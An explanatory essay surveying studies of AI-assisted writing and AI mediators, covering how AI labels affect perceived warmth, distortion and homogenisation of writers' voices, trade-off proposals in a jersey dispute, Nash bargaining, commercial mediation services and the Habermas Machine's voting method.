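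In their first study, 119 people imagined organising a neighbourhood event with a friend called John. The event went badly, and John sent a message that either apologised or blamed the participant. For half the participants, the message ended with a note that parts of it "were written with the help of AI". They then rated from 1 to 9 how likely a warm person would be to write like this, and how likely a cold person would be. The researchers combined the two ratings:

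score = warm / (warm + cold)

If someone rates a warm person at 6 and a cold person at 2, the score is 0.75, so the message is good evidence of warmth. A score of 0.5 means the message isn't evidence either way. With the label, the score for John's apology fell from 0.75 to 0.50 and the score for the message of blame rose from 0.39 to 0.50, though the rise could be due to chance.

In the second study, which added a thank-you message and a boastful one, 280 people rated John's warmth from 1 to 7.

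| Message | Warmth without label | Warmth with label |
|---|---|---|
| Thanks | 5.59 | 4.76 |
| Apology | 5.83 | 4.75 |
| Brag | 4.08 | 4.31 |
| Blame | 4.08 | 4.22 |

The label lowered John's warmth ratings by about 0.9 standard deviations when he said thanks and 1.3 when he apologised, which are large effects. It didn't make him seem colder when he bragged or blamed someone. The small rises in his warmth ratings in those two rows aren't statistically significant, so the study is better evidence that the label does no extra harm to a cold message than that it helps. This still counts against the first explanation, since a general dislike of AI users would have lowered all four ratings.

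When asked why John had used AI, most participants assumed he had trouble finding the words, was dealing with a sensitive topic or was short of time. Only 9 of 145 coded reasons concerned bad character. However, the label also lowered ratings of his competence, even for a message that couldn't make him look colder. The average rating across the four messages fell from 4.70 to 4.09.

GPT-4 wrote all of John's messages, including the unlabelled apology that earned him the highest rating. The situations were also imagined, with nothing at stake. In a real dispute, a buyer can also judge the seller by earlier behaviour, so one labelled apology might matter less.

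### Hidden help earns trust

Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) studied the effects of AI writing help that readers don't know about in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*. They had 1,501 British adults write paragraphs about political issues. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o then produced another version, which the writers could edit until it reflected their opinion. The writers made changes only 23% of the time and preferred the AI's version to their own in 63% of cases.

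About 10,000 other people rated the paragraphs without any mention of AI. With AI help, the same writers seemed more confident (by 7.8 points out of 100), friendlier (4.5), less angry (3.7) and more extreme in their opinions (4.5). They also seemed better educated and richer.

The researchers then measured trust with a money game. In each round, 802 new readers each had 20 pence and decided how much to give the writer of a paragraph, who would receive three times that amount and could return some of it. Readers gave 1.56 pence more for AI-assisted paragraphs than for unassisted ones. The increase was largest, at 2.49 pence, where the AI had changed the impression of the writer a lot and so misled readers most. It was only 0.58 pence where the AI had hardly changed that impression. In a further test, the AI-assisted paragraphs were also more persuasive.

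People who use an AI agent to edit their messages may have a reason to hide it, even where the law or a marketplace requires them to disclose it. A camera seller, for example, may seem more trustworthy if they use the agent secretly but less trustworthy if they admit it, even if the messages are identical.

Most writers disliked the idea of seeming more extreme, but warning another 669 writers about this made no reliable difference to how often they edited the AI's text or preferred it. Telling the model to preserve the writer's position didn't help significantly either. Generating several versions and using trained models to pick the one that should distort the writer's position least cut the exaggeration by 55%. But the share of cases in which writers preferred the AI's version dropped from 59% to 49%, probably because the AI now also made them seem less confident and clear. A company that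 wants people to use its writing tool therefore has little reason to use this method.

Political paragraphs from strangers are an extreme case because readers had only the text to judge by, whereas a buyer who meets the seller in person has other evidence.

### Who stays in the conversation

If AI help makes people seem friendlier, it might also affect whom they choose to talk to. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation*, by Huq, Claggett and Shirado, reports an experiment in which groups of 6 to 15 Americans split into chat rooms of three or four to discuss a controversial topic on which their opinions differed widely. After each of four three-minute rounds, they could stay, move to another room or open a new one.

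The main experiment had 20 sessions for each of three conditions. In one, participants had no help. In the other two, GPT-4o suggested a message whenever someone in the room posted, and participants could send it, edit it or ignore it. In the *individual* assistance condition, GPT-4o used only the participant's own position and was instructed to reinforce it "even if it is divisive". In the *relational* assistance condition, it also used the positions of the others in the room and was instructed to acknowledge their points and look for common ground without abandoning the participant's view.

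The researchers measured segregation as the correlation, from −1 to 1, between the opinions of people who shared a room. A high value means that people mostly talked to those who agreed with them. Segregation fell by 0.135 over the session with relational assistance, a significant reduction compared with no help. It didn't change significantly with individual assistance, though the rooms' average opinions drifted further apart than they did without help.

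About a third of participants changed rooms after each round, and neither kind of assistance altered that share, but where they moved differed depending on the assistance. Only 6.4% ever changed their position on the topic, so the rooms became more mixed almost entirely because people with different views ended up together.

The researchers attribute this to tone. Without help, people wrote less positively the further their opinions were from those of the others in the room. With relational assistance, this decline almost disappeared. Rooms with many positive messages also tended to have a wider range of opinions in the next round. But this is only a fairly weak correlation, so the experiment gives stronger evidence that relational assistance reduced segregation than that tone was the reason.

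With relational assistance, AI-generated messages made up 37.0% of the total, and a quarter of participants never sent one. The AI's tone was still prominent because the participants who relied on the AI most also posted most. Across both kinds of assistance, participants made no changes to 96.3% of the suggestions they adopted.

In 20 further sessions, participants saw a permanent on-screen reminder to acknowledge others and find common ground, but got no suggested messages. They wrote slightly more positively, but segregation stayed about the same. Suggested messages therefore seem to have more effect than a reminder, although these sessions took place the following year and weren't part of the original random assignment.

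Each session involved only 12 minutes of discussion among anonymous strangers, who could leave easily. Keeping people in a discussion is also good only if they are safe there.

Less direct contact can also help, but the evidence is weaker. In *GroupEnvoy* (Hata, Chujo and colleagues, 2026), Japanese students received the views of Chinese students at their university either from an agent that joined the discussion and spoke for the Chinese group or from a written transcript. On most measures, attitudes improved over time in both conditions. The agent seemed to reduce anxiety about contact more than the transcript did, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Some participants also relied on the agent instead of trying to see the Chinese students' perspective themselves, and found it hard to picture the individuals it spoke for.

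### The loss of individual voice

Readers also learn about writers from their style, but AI help tends to make people sound alike and so harder to tell apart. In the study by Röttger and colleagues, readers' ratings of the writers became more uniform on 22 of 29 characteristics. Confidence ratings rose by 18.3 points for writers who had seemed unconfident in their own words, but by only 2.6 for those who had already seemed confident. Asking the AI only to improve a finished paragraph reduced the distortions but didn't remove them.

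*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) examines whose style people move towards when they write with AI suggestions. The researchers asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write in English about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival, and to write an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. GPT-4o suggested up to ten words at a time to some of them as they typed.

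The researchers converted each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and style, then calculated how similar the lists were. The average similarity between Indian and American texts was 0.48 without AI and 0.54 with it. When only the Indians used AI, their writing moved towards that of unaided Americans. The Americans' writing moved about half as far towards that of unaided Indians when only the Americans used AI. A program that guessed from the leave request whether the writer was Indian or American was right 82.9% of the time when people wrote without AI and 60% when they wrote with it, so the change went beyond obvious references to food and festivals. It also wasn't mainly due to corrected grammar.

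The essays written with AI suggestions lost cultural detail. Without AI, one participant described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with their family at Diwali and lighting earthen lamps. An essay written with suggestions called the festival a time of "happiness and warmth", with gifts and family gatherings, which would also describe Christmas. The model's first suggestion was always Christmas for a festival and pizza or sushi for a food.

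The study had only 118 writers, and comparing every text with every other makes its statistics look more certain than such a small sample justifies. GPT-4o is also an old model by now, and an instruction about the writer's background might help. But *Technohybridism* (Liapis and Panagopoulos, 2026) lists several other experiments with similar results. In one, stories written with AI ideas seemed more creative individually but were more alike as a group.

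People also notice the loss in their own writing. In *Rewriting the Self*, Yang, Yessenbayev and colleagues (2026) had 28 people, nearly all graduate students, write about a stressful experience, which GPT-4o then retold more constructively. Most felt better afterwards. They also felt that the new version was less their own, and closer to who they wanted to be than to who they were.

### When people accept the help

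*Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026) summarises research in which people who use AI writing tools consider them acceptable for formal messages but inauthentic for close relationships. This fits what Khadpe and colleagues found. An AI label takes little away from a seller's delivery notice because people don't judge the seller's character by it, but an apology is supposed to reveal something about the person who makes it. Yang and colleagues cite work in which recipients found AI-generated apologies hollow and wanted something more personal before they would forgive.

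The review *Human 2.0?* concludes that people object less to AI itself than to the impression that the sender has outsourced a personal effort. The same distinction matters in romantic messages. *ChatGPT, help me draft a breakup text* (2026) reports that many users argue their feelings are sincere even if the phrasing isn't theirs. Their partners mostly react badly when they find out, but some see the use of AI as a sign that the sender cared enough to get the words right.

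Some couples consult the AI together, so neither partner has to disclose using it. A third-party mediator may have this advantage over an editor that works for one side. When a buyer and a seller can both see the mediator's messages under its own name, neither has to wonder whether the mediator wrote the other's messages.

In other settings, people will suspect that an AI is involved whether or not it is. *Are you an AI?* (2026) examines crisis counselling in which clients suspected that they were talking to a machine. Counsellors who acknowledged the doubt and reassured the client had much better outcomes than those who avoided the subject, though this may be partly because better counsellors are more likely to respond openly. A camera seller whose buyer asks "Did you write this yourself?" can honestly offer the same reassurance only if they did write it.

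## Proposing terms in a dispute

Politer messages may keep a buyer and a seller talking, but they don't settle who pays, so many mediating agents also suggest terms. The most useful suggestions let each person give up something minor to get something important, which is possible because two people in a dispute rarely care equally about every issue.

### Trading one issue for another

In the live experiment by Hale and Gratch, a buyer and a seller dispute the sale of a basketball jersey. The buyer ordered it for a sick nephew, thinks the seller sent the wrong one, and wants a refund. The seller says the buyer misread the listing. Each has posted a negative review of the other, so they argue about the refund, the reviews and who should apologise.

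Both sides divide 100 points among the results they want, and a formula then scores any settlement:

U(*a*) = Σ *w*(*i*, *a*) × *ℓ*(*i*, *a*)

Here *a* is the buyer or the seller, *w* is the weight that person gives to issue *i*, and *ℓ* is the level they achieve on it, from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). The formula adds up the results for all issues. A partial refund counts as 0.5 for both sides.

The buyer's weights were the same in every dispute: 57 for a refund, 16 for getting the seller's review removed, 14 for keeping their own review and 13 for an apology. Suppose a seller gives 20 points to avoiding a refund, 50 to getting the buyer's review removed, 15 to keeping their own review and 15 to an apology. If the seller pays a full refund, both sides remove their reviews and neither apologizes, the buyer scores 57 + 16 = 73 and the seller scores 50. The table compares this with some other outcomes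 without apologies.

| Outcome | Buyer | Seller | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full refund, both reviews removed | 73 | 50 | 123 |
| Full refund, only the buyer's review removed | 57 | 65 | 122 |
| Partial refund, both reviews removed | 44.5 | 60 | 104.5 |
| No refund, both reviews kept | 14 | 35 | 49 |
| One side walks away | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The total is high in the first two rows because the refund takes 20 points from this seller and gives the buyer 57, while losing the review takes 14 points from the buyer and gives the seller 50. Splitting the money looks fairer but produces a smaller total.

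Apologies would add up to 28 points to any of these deals, since the formula deducts no points for making one. People in a real quarrel may feel they lose something by apologizing. In one transcript, the two sides had practically agreed on a return and a full refund, but then could not agree on the reviews and the apology, and the dispute ended without a deal.

A trade can achieve more when the two sides divide their points more differently. Hale and Gratch measure this difference as 1 minus the cosine similarity of the weights. It is 0 if both sides divide their points in the same way and 1 if they care about entirely different issues. It is 0.37 for the seller above but 0.08 for a seller with the participants' average weights (39 for avoiding the refund and 30 for removing the buyer's review), so many of the sellers had much less to gain from a trade.

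### A live test with angry sellers

In the experiment, 164 Americans played the seller. GPT-4o always played the buyer, because human buyers often don't get angry enough for the dispute to need a mediator. Some sellers had an AI mediator, in which GPT-5 mini decided when to speak and GPT-5 wrote the messages. Others had a human mediator with no particular training, recruited from the same crowdsourcing site. The rest had no mediator. Both kinds of mediator had nearly the same instructions, could see each side's weights and could speak after every message. After eight messages, either side could propose a final deal or walk away. Walking away cost everybody their bonus.

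| | AI mediator | Human mediator | No mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputes | 55 | 50 | 59 |
| Ended in an impasse | 47.3% | 58.0% | 54.2% |
| Interventions per dispute | 7.1 | 6.2 | – |
| Share of openings used to suggest a trade-off | 0.38 | 0.07 | – |

The impasse rates don't differ significantly, but the AI mediator may still have helped. An experiment would need more than 300 disputes per condition to reliably detect a gap as large as the one between the AI and human mediators.

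AI and human mediators differed most clearly in their suggestions. An AI mediator might offer a choice between two packages: the buyer apologises and the seller removes the review and gives 20% store credit, or the buyer returns the jersey at their own cost for a full refund and both post neutral updates. A typical human mediator told the parties that both would "have to make some compromises". The AI's packages give the parties something to accept or reject. They also add terms, such as store credit, that weren't on the list of issues and that the points formula can't score. The librarian in *Getting to Yes* did something similar when she settled a quarrel over whether to open a window by opening one in the next room.

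Deals also seemed to improve. As the potential for trade-offs grew, the total score rose more with AI mediators than with human ones, though this was only marginally significant (p = .056). The effect was significant for the sellers' own points but not for the buyers'. The analysis left out disputes without a mediator, so it can't show that an AI mediator gets better deals than no mediator. Walking away counts as 0, so the scores reflect both how many disputes settled and how good the settlements were.

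The sellers also calmed down. GPT-4.1 rated the emotions in each message on a scale from 0 to 1, and the sellers' average negative emotion fell from 0.24 just before an AI intervention to 0.18 just after it. It didn't fall significantly after human interventions, or at the points in unmediated disputes where GPT-5 mini would have called for an intervention. The last comparison matters because people may calm down by themselves after an outburst.

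However, GPT-4.1's emotion ratings were imperfect. Its scores for anger correlated moderately with people's ratings of the same messages (0.58), but its scores for sadness (0.10) and fear (0.03) barely correlated with them. Fear and anger showed the strongest signs of falling, so part of the apparent calming comes from fear scores that had almost no relation to what human readers noticed.

Using GPT-4o as the buyer is a bigger limitation. When two people play out the same scenario, about one dispute in five ends in an impasse. More than half did in this study, so GPT-4o was either a much harder opponent than a typical person or made sellers angrier. A human buyer might also be less receptive to an AI mediator's suggestions than GPT-4o was. The human mediators were novices and the disputes took place entirely in text, so the results don't show how an AI mediator compares with a professional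 working in person.

### Earlier comparisons and simulations

In some earlier studies, people judged an AI mediator's messages, which were never sent to anyone. For *Robots in the Middle*, Tan, Westermann and colleagues (2024) wrote 50 four-message disputes about matters such as lost parcels, noisy dogs and insurance claims. For each dispute, a human and GPT-4o chose up to three of the 13 moves in a Canadian government guide for mediators. The moves include encouraging the parties to exchange information, suggesting a break and proposing solutions.

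Evaluators who didn't know which choices were GPT-4o's rated its choice of moves as equal to or better than the human's in 62% of cases. That figure includes ties; they preferred GPT-4o's choice in 22 cases and the human's in 19. GPT-4o had a larger lead in writing messages, which it did using the moves the human had chosen. The evaluators rated its messages equal or better in 84% of cases and strictly better in 60%. But the researchers wrote the competing messages themselves, and neither they nor the evaluators had mediation experience or were native English speakers. GPT-4o's fluent English may have given it an advantage that would matter less in a real dispute.

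*Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?* (Hale, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of the jersey dispute between two people. It extended a 2025 study in which GPT-4 read the conversations and rated the need to intervene after each exchange. GPT-4's ratings averaged 5.5 out of 10 for disputes that ended in an impasse and 3.2 for those that ended in agreement. Then 106 people each compared an intervention by GPT-4 with one by a novice, and 71 preferred GPT-4's.

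The researchers also had novices mediate 98 live disputes. The parties settled 81% of the disputes in which the mediator spoke and 77% of those in which the mediator stayed silent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers then gave GPT-4o the transcripts without the mediators' messages and had it mark where it would have spoken. Of the half of disputes in which the novice's timing was closest to GPT-4o's, 11% ended in an impasse, compared with 29% of the other half.

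Hale and colleagues conclude that novice mediators do better when they act more like an LLM. Novices whose timing matched GPT-4o's more closely did have fewer impasses, but this may be because some disputes were calm. In a calm dispute, neither the novice nor GPT-4o has any reason to speak, so their timing matches perfectly, and the dispute would probably have ended well anyway. Similar reasons for intervening were also linked to fewer impasses. That comparison left out mediators who stayed silent, so it avoids this problem, but it still can't show that the mediators' behaviour caused the better outcomes.

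Simulations can test a complete mediation with a proposal in it, at the price of removing the people. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research*, built AgentMediation from 330 civil disputes in a database of China's Supreme People's Court. LLMs play the parties and the mediator in five stages:

1. Everyone receives a summary of the dispute.
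2. The parties state their claims.
3. The mediator receives the facts and drafts a proposal, with the points of contention and the relevant laws.
4. The parties accept it, reject it or suggest changes, for up to five rounds.
5. The mediator presents a final proposal, which succeeds only if every party accepts it.

Across more than 14,000 of these mediations, the success rate depended on the parties' instructions and the cause of the dispute. When DeepSeek-V3 played every role without special instructions, 82% succeeded. The rate fell to 29% when one party was instructed to compete and to 11% when all of them were, but it rose to 99% when everyone was instructed to compromise. When the researchers added misconduct such as deception to the cases, 36% succeeded, compared with 68% when they added an external cause such as a natural disaster.

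When all the parties had instructions to put others' interests first, 97% of proposals succeeded, but the parties' satisfaction averaged only 53 out of 100, compared with 61 when they had instructions to collaborate. Chen and colleagues call this a surface-level consensus, in which people agree outwardly while their needs go unmet. The danger is plausible, but satisfaction is the least reliable of their measures. The model's ratings of satisfaction agreed only weakly with those of legal experts (a kappa of 0.36), and the experts agreed just as weakly with each other.

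The simulated mediator also missed most of the relevant legal provisions. DeepSeek-V3 cited 30% of those that human experts had listed for the cases, and at most 36% with a legal search tool. Yet in half of 20 cases, legal experts preferred the simulated mediator's preliminary proposals to those in mediations reconstructed by human experts. They preferred the human ones in only a tenth. The models are old now, but the findings are a warning that a well-written proposal may overlook relevant law.

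### Choosing between good deals

After finding a trade, a mediator may still have to choose among several good deals that favour different people. Negotiators often don't find any of these deals. In *From Chats to Markets*, a 2026 study of LLM agents that bargain for a buyer and a seller, the agents reached agreement easily, but Claude, the model that most often found an efficient deal (one that left no value unclaimed), did so in only 21.2% of tasks. Many of Claude's deals were also lopsided. GPT-5.4's deals were both efficient and reasonably balanced in just 8.1% of tasks.

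The study defined "reasonably balanced" by multiplying the two sides' gains, an idea from the mathematician John Nash. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) defines the Nash bargaining solution as the deal that maximises the product of everyone's gains over what they would get without a deal. Suppose two people can share 10 dollars but get nothing if they disagree. A 5–5 split gives a product of 25, a 7–3 split gives 21 and a 9–1 split gives 9, so the Nash solution is an equal split.

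In the jersey dispute, walking away counts as 0, so the gains equal the points. The product of the two sides' gains is 73 × 50 = 3,650 if both reviews are removed and 57 × 65 = 3,705 if the seller keeps their review. A mediator that maximises the total would ask for both reviews to be removed (123 points against 122), while one that maximises the product, as Nash proposed, would let the seller's review stay.

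*Sequential Deliberation for Social Choice* (2017) sets out Nash's argument for the product. He wrote down four conditions that a good solution should meet:

- No other deal is better for both sides.
- The method treats the two sides alike.
- The result doesn't change if one side measures its points on a different scale.
- Removing a deal that nobody would have chosen makes no difference.

Nash proved that only the deal with the largest product of the parties' gains meets all four conditions. His proof assumes a continuous range of possible results, so it doesn't apply to a short list of packages.

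Meeting the third condition is the main advantage of multiplying points over adding them. If the seller's points were worth twice as much, all the products would double and their order would stay the same. But the totals would change from 123 and 122 to 173 and 187, reversing their order. Adding points makes sense only if one of the buyer's points is worth as much as one of the seller's, and giving each of them 100 points doesn't ensure that.

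Much also depends on what each side gets without a deal. Hale and Gratch scored walking away as 0, but in practice it would leave the seller with the money and both reviews in place. By the weights above, that is worth 14 points to the buyer and 35 to the seller. Compared with that outcome, removing both reviews gains the buyer 59 points and the seller 15, for a product of 885. If the seller's review stays, the gains are 43 and 30, for a product of 1,290. The case for letting the seller keep it is now much stronger, because the seller loses less if talks fail.

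If the parties to a legal dispute don't settle, they usually go to trial. A claimant with a 60% chance of winning £10,000, who will spend £3,000 win or lose, can expect 0.6 × £10,000 − £3,000 = £3,000. In *AI can now resolve commercial disputes. Is the world ready?*, Greig (2025), a commercial mediator, recalls that GPT-3 produced a calculation of this kind without being asked, and notes that newer models can take in hundreds of pages of documents. The hard part is estimating the chance of winning. A claimant who believes it is 90% will value the trial at £6,000 and find an offer of £5,000 insulting.

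### Getting preferences out of people

Few people can say what a deal is worth to them in points. The developer of Mediator.ai, who posts as sanity, explained in *Show HN* that this is why mediators hardly use Nash's solution. Mediator.ai replaces the points with comparisons:

1. An LLM interviews each party separately about what they want.
2. Using these interviews, an LLM compares draft agreements in pairs and picks the one that the party would prefer.
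3. The system turns these choices into an estimate of how much each draft is worth to each party.
4. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best drafts, searches for an agreement that everyone is likely to accept.

A common way to carry out the third step is to assume that larger differences in value produce more consistent choices. If the LLM picks draft A over draft B for the buyer in three out of four comparisons, the standard formula puts A's value above B's by ln(0.75 / 0.25), or about 1.1 units. Nash's method also requires the value of having no deal, so "walk away" must be one of the options compared.

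This is easier than asking people for numbers, but it relies on an LLM's prediction of what they would choose. The LLM may also choose consistently between options when the person barely cares about the difference. For example, it would always choose a refund of $50 over one of $49, and the formula would then treat the extra dollar as hugely important.

Other designs need less information from the parties. In *Using utility graphs to search for Pareto-optimal outcomes* (2025), the mediator asks for preferences and bids in rounds, so nobody has to reveal all their priorities at the start. *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities* describes a mediator that learns only the direction in which each party would most like to change the current proposal, so it never needs to compare how much two people value something.

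A mediator can misjudge people's preferences even when it uses a good method of asking about them. In Hale and Gratch's experiment, sellers stated their preferences again afterwards, and the correlation between the two rankings was only moderate (0.58). In the jersey example, moving just one of the seller's points from keeping their review to avoiding the refund reverses Nash's choice, with products of 3,650 and 3,648. When two deals are this close, the mediator has no good reason to present only one.

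People can also lie, and *Random Assignment Under Bi-Valued Utilities* (2020) proves that Nash's method can reward them for it even when they value each item at either 1 or 0. Suppose the jersey buyer falsely claims that the credit card company will step in if the talks fail, and that this is worth 30 points. The product of the apparent gains is now 43 × 50 = 2,150 with both reviews removed and 27 × 65 = 1,755 with the seller's review kept. The program therefore switches to removing both reviews, and the buyer gets 16 extra points. But if the buyer claims 75 points, no deal in the table looks good enough, and both sides lose.

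Some commenters on the Mediator.ai post objected that the method ignores power, because a party that cares little about the outcome can threaten to block any deal. Another replied that it takes power into account, since a party with less to lose gets a better result. Both have a point. The method gives each side a deal it should prefer to an impasse, but if the impasse would be unfair, the deal can be unfair too. A tenant who can't afford to move will probably get a poor deal if the method treats the threat of eviction as a legitimate starting point.

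### From PERSUADER to commercial services

Programs proposed settlements decades before LLMs. PERSUADER, which Sycara (1988) described in *Patching up Old Plans*, handled made-up disputes between companies and unions by adapting old contracts. In one example, the union of an aircraft parts maker wanted a 15% pay rise and a 7% rise in pensions, and the company offered nothing. The program worked as follows:

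1. It found the contract of a similar firm, with rises of 10% for pay and 4% for pensions.
2. It adjusted them to 12% and 5% because of differences in industry and region.
3. It found that the company couldn't afford this, but that a similar firm had solved the problem by raising its prices. Customers for aircraft frames would tolerate higher prices, so it kept the figures.
4. It noticed that the company had recently made losses of 3%, and a rule told it to reduce the rises by half that percentage. This led to 10.5% for pay and 3.5% for pensions.
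5. It searched its memory for similar contracts that had failed, and found a problem with the planned clause on subcontracting.

PERSUADER drew its figures from precedents instead of simply proposing the midpoint pay rise of 7.5%, so it could give reasons for its proposal. If one side refused, the program either improved the proposal or produced arguments to change that side's view of it (Sycara, 1990, *Dispute Mediation*).

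Later systems relied more on the parties' own preferences. Tan and colleagues mention ICANS, which Ernest Thiessen developed in 1993 to guide people towards an agreement based on the preferences they entered. Thiessen later headed the company behind Smartsettle. According to *A Framework for AI-Supported Mediation in Community-based Online Collaboration*, the Dutch service Rechtwijzer asked people for their positions and priorities and then recommended solutions. Vertin (2024) lists other commercial services, including Cybersettle and Modria.

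Smartsettle ONE became known for a small claim in England in 2019. A trainer was demanding about £2,000 in unpaid fees for a counselling course, and telephone mediation had failed. The two sides then made offers by moving flags along a slider. According to Legal Futures' *Robot mediator settles first ever court case*, each side could see the other's green flag but not the yellow one, which marked a secret bid. The software learned from the bids, nudged the parties towards a settlement without revealing the secret ones, and rewarded whoever made the greater effort to settle. The parties settled in less than an hour. The Law Gazette attributes the claim that this was a first to Graham Ross, the mediator who had introduced the parties to the tool and worked with the Smartsettle team.

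Nick Chan, the director of an arbitration centre in Hong Kong, pointed out in The Standard in November 2026 that the case involved a single sum of money, so the software had no issues to trade. Chan argues that many disputes are about reputation or dignity, where a sincere apology can be worth more than money, and that human mediators should therefore lead the important moments. The jersey dispute partly supports this, because the formula can assign 13 points to an apology but can't determine whether the buyer will find it sincere.

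AI-driven mediation is not yet the norm, though interest is growing, according to the Program on Negotiation's *AI Mediation*. One service, Resolution.inc (2026), opened to businesses in October 2026 and handles disputes over matters such as refunds and unpaid bills. Each side privately enters the terms it would accept. If the terms overlap, the platform proposes an agreement, which becomes final only when both sides accept it. Either side can ask for a human mediator. AI agents can also act for either side, but agreements above certain amounts need extra confirmation from a person.

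The company's parent, Levelheaded, reports that it has handled more than 3,000 cases since 2023 and resolved 81% of those that "reached a mediation outcome", in an average of 12 days. Levelheaded's mediators handled these cases before the platform opened, and the percentage leaves out any that never reached an outcome. The more relevant claim is that at one property management firm, more than half of agreements now close without a human mediator. That figure covers only agreements, so it doesn't show how many disputes the software failed to settle.

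Even when the terms each side would accept overlap, the software must choose which deal to propose. Suppose the camera buyer would accept any payment from 20 dollars up, and the seller would pay up to 40. If the software always proposes the middle, they settle on 30, but a buyer who overstates their minimum as 36 gets 38. Eidenmüller (2024), in *Game Over*, expects quick agreements in the middle of a visible range to become common and skilled negotiators to respond by shifting the range. An experienced marketplace seller will learn to shift the range much sooner than someone who buys one camera.

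### Should a mediator propose terms at all?

Mediators disagree about whether they should propose terms. In facilitative mediation, the mediator helps the parties communicate and leaves them to find their own solution. In evaluative mediation, the mediator also assesses the dispute and suggests how to settle it. Hale and Gratch think that LLMs may naturally lean towards the evaluative style. Their AI mediator had instructions to let people resolve the dispute themselves if possible, but it suggested trade-offs at more than a third of its openings.

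Tan and colleagues took the facilitative side when they explained why GPT-4o's messages did better. The human writers often proposed very specific solutions or said who was at fault, and the evaluators marked them down because this may not be a mediator's job. In one dispute, somebody refused to delete a photo of another person from social media. The human writer told the person refusing that they had to delete it because keeping it was illegal. GPT-4o suggested replacing it with a picture that both people found funny, and the evaluator preferred this. But a mediator that avoids taking sides can end up treating a right as negotiable. GPT-4o's message was also a proposal, and arguably a worse one for the person in the photo, who was entitled to more than a replacement.

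The Canadian guide that Tan and colleagues used lists proposing solutions among a mediator's ordinary tasks. This can help because people in a dispute are often unwilling to reveal what they would accept, such as withdrawing a review in return for a refund, since the other side could exploit it. A mediator who knows both sides' priorities can suggest the exchange without either side offering it first. Accepting a third party's idea may also feel less like giving in than accepting the other side's.

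A proposal can reveal what the mediator was told in private. If the mediator suggests a full refund if the buyer removes their review, the buyer can guess that the seller cares most about that review and may ask for more. Smartsettle at least keeps the bids secret. A mediator that writes freely has to consider what each suggestion reveals, and should probably propose some trades only after both sides have agreed to let it use what they told it.

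The bigger concern is that a suggestion from a neutral party carries more weight than an offer from an opponent. The parties can refuse it, but they may assume the mediator has worked out what is fair, when it has only maximised a total or a product that somebody else chose. PERSUADER went further by treating a refusal as an obstacle and producing arguments to change the party's view.

Making several proposals reduces this risk. In the jersey dispute, the AI could present the two best deals, explain that one is slightly better for the buyer and the other for the seller, and let them decide whether the seller's review stays up.

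## Drafting a statement that a group can accept

The forum traders debating a common rule on returns have no refund or review to bargain with. They need a text that most of them can accept. A facilitator could listen to everyone and write one, but that takes time and skill, and some members may suspect the facilitator of favouring a side. The best-studied automated alternative is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues built at Google DeepMind and describe in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, whom they credit with the idea that rational people will reach agreement when they deliberate under ideal conditions.

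### From opinions to a statement

The members of a group, usually five, never talk to each other. They deal only with the system, much as the parties to a dispute may each meet a mediator in private. One question takes about 15 minutes:

1. Each person privately writes an opinion of 10 to 200 words, usually with reasons.
2. An LLM reads all the opinions and writes 16 candidate statements for the group.
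3. A second, smaller model predicts how each person would rank the candidates, judging by what that person wrote.
4. A program treats the predicted rankings as votes and holds an election. The system repeats steps 2 to 4 to produce several winners.
5. The participants rank these winners themselves, and a real election picks one.
6. Each person privately writes a critique of it.
7. The LLM uses the critiques, the opinions and the first statement to write new candidates, which go through both kinds of election again.
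8. Each person chooses between the first statement and the revised one.

Both models are versions of Chinchilla, a 2022 LLM. The researchers split earlier participants' rankings into pairs and trained the smaller model on them, using the same standard formula that can turn comparisons of draft agreements into values.

An explainer on the forum LessWrong, *habermas machine*, describes a session on compulsory voting. The first winning statement mostly opposed compulsion. It also proposed that the government invest in other ways of raising turnout, which none of the participants had suggested. Four of the five participants eventually agreed that the government shouldn't fine people for not voting. The fifth still disagreed, and had stopped contributing by the second round.

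### Five traders and three statements

Suppose five traders have to choose between three statements about damage when nobody knows when it happened: the seller pays (A), the seller and buyer share the cost (B), or the buyer pays (C). Two traders rank them A, B, C. Two rank them C, B, A. The fifth ranks them B, A, C. The Habermas Machine counts such rankings by the Schulze method, which compares the statements two at a time.

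| Comparison | Votes for the first | Votes for the second |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 2 | 3 |
| B against C | 3 | 2 |
| A against C | 3 | 2 |

B beats each of the others 3 to 2, so it wins, although only one trader ranked it first. If only first choices counted, A and C would tie with two votes each. A run-off that eliminates the statement with the fewest first choices would remove B, and A would then beat C.

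Sometimes no statement beats all the others. Suppose four of nine traders rank the statements A, B, C, three rank them B, C, A and two rank them C, A, B. Then A beats B by 6 to 3, B beats C by 7 to 2, and C beats A by 5 to 4. The Schulze method also compares chains of wins, where a chain is as strong as its weakest win. C's win over A has 5 votes, but the chain from A through B to C has at least 6 at every step, so A wins.

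The method can also handle near-duplicates, which a single model writing 16 drafts is likely to produce. If five drafts were slightly different versions of a proposal to share the cost, counting only first choices would split the supporters' votes among them. Under the Schulze method, the extra versions neither help nor harm the proposal.

### Why rankings, and what they don't prevent

A ranking shows that a trader prefers C to B, but not by how much. A designer could instead have everyone score the statements and add up the scores. Several of the machine's designers point out in a later paper (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*) that this assumes strength of feeling can be compared between people, and that it rewards those who exaggerate how much they like or dislike a statement. Adding points in the jersey dispute had the first of these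 problems too.

Suppose every trader honestly gives 6 out of 10 to their first choice, 5 to their second and 4 to their third. B wins with 26 points, ahead of A with 25 and C with 24. Then one of the two traders who want the buyer to pay exaggerates, giving C a 10 and the other statements 0. C rises to 28 points and A and B fall to 21, so the least popular statement wins. If the traders ranked the statements instead, that trader's vote would still be C, B, A, and B would still win.

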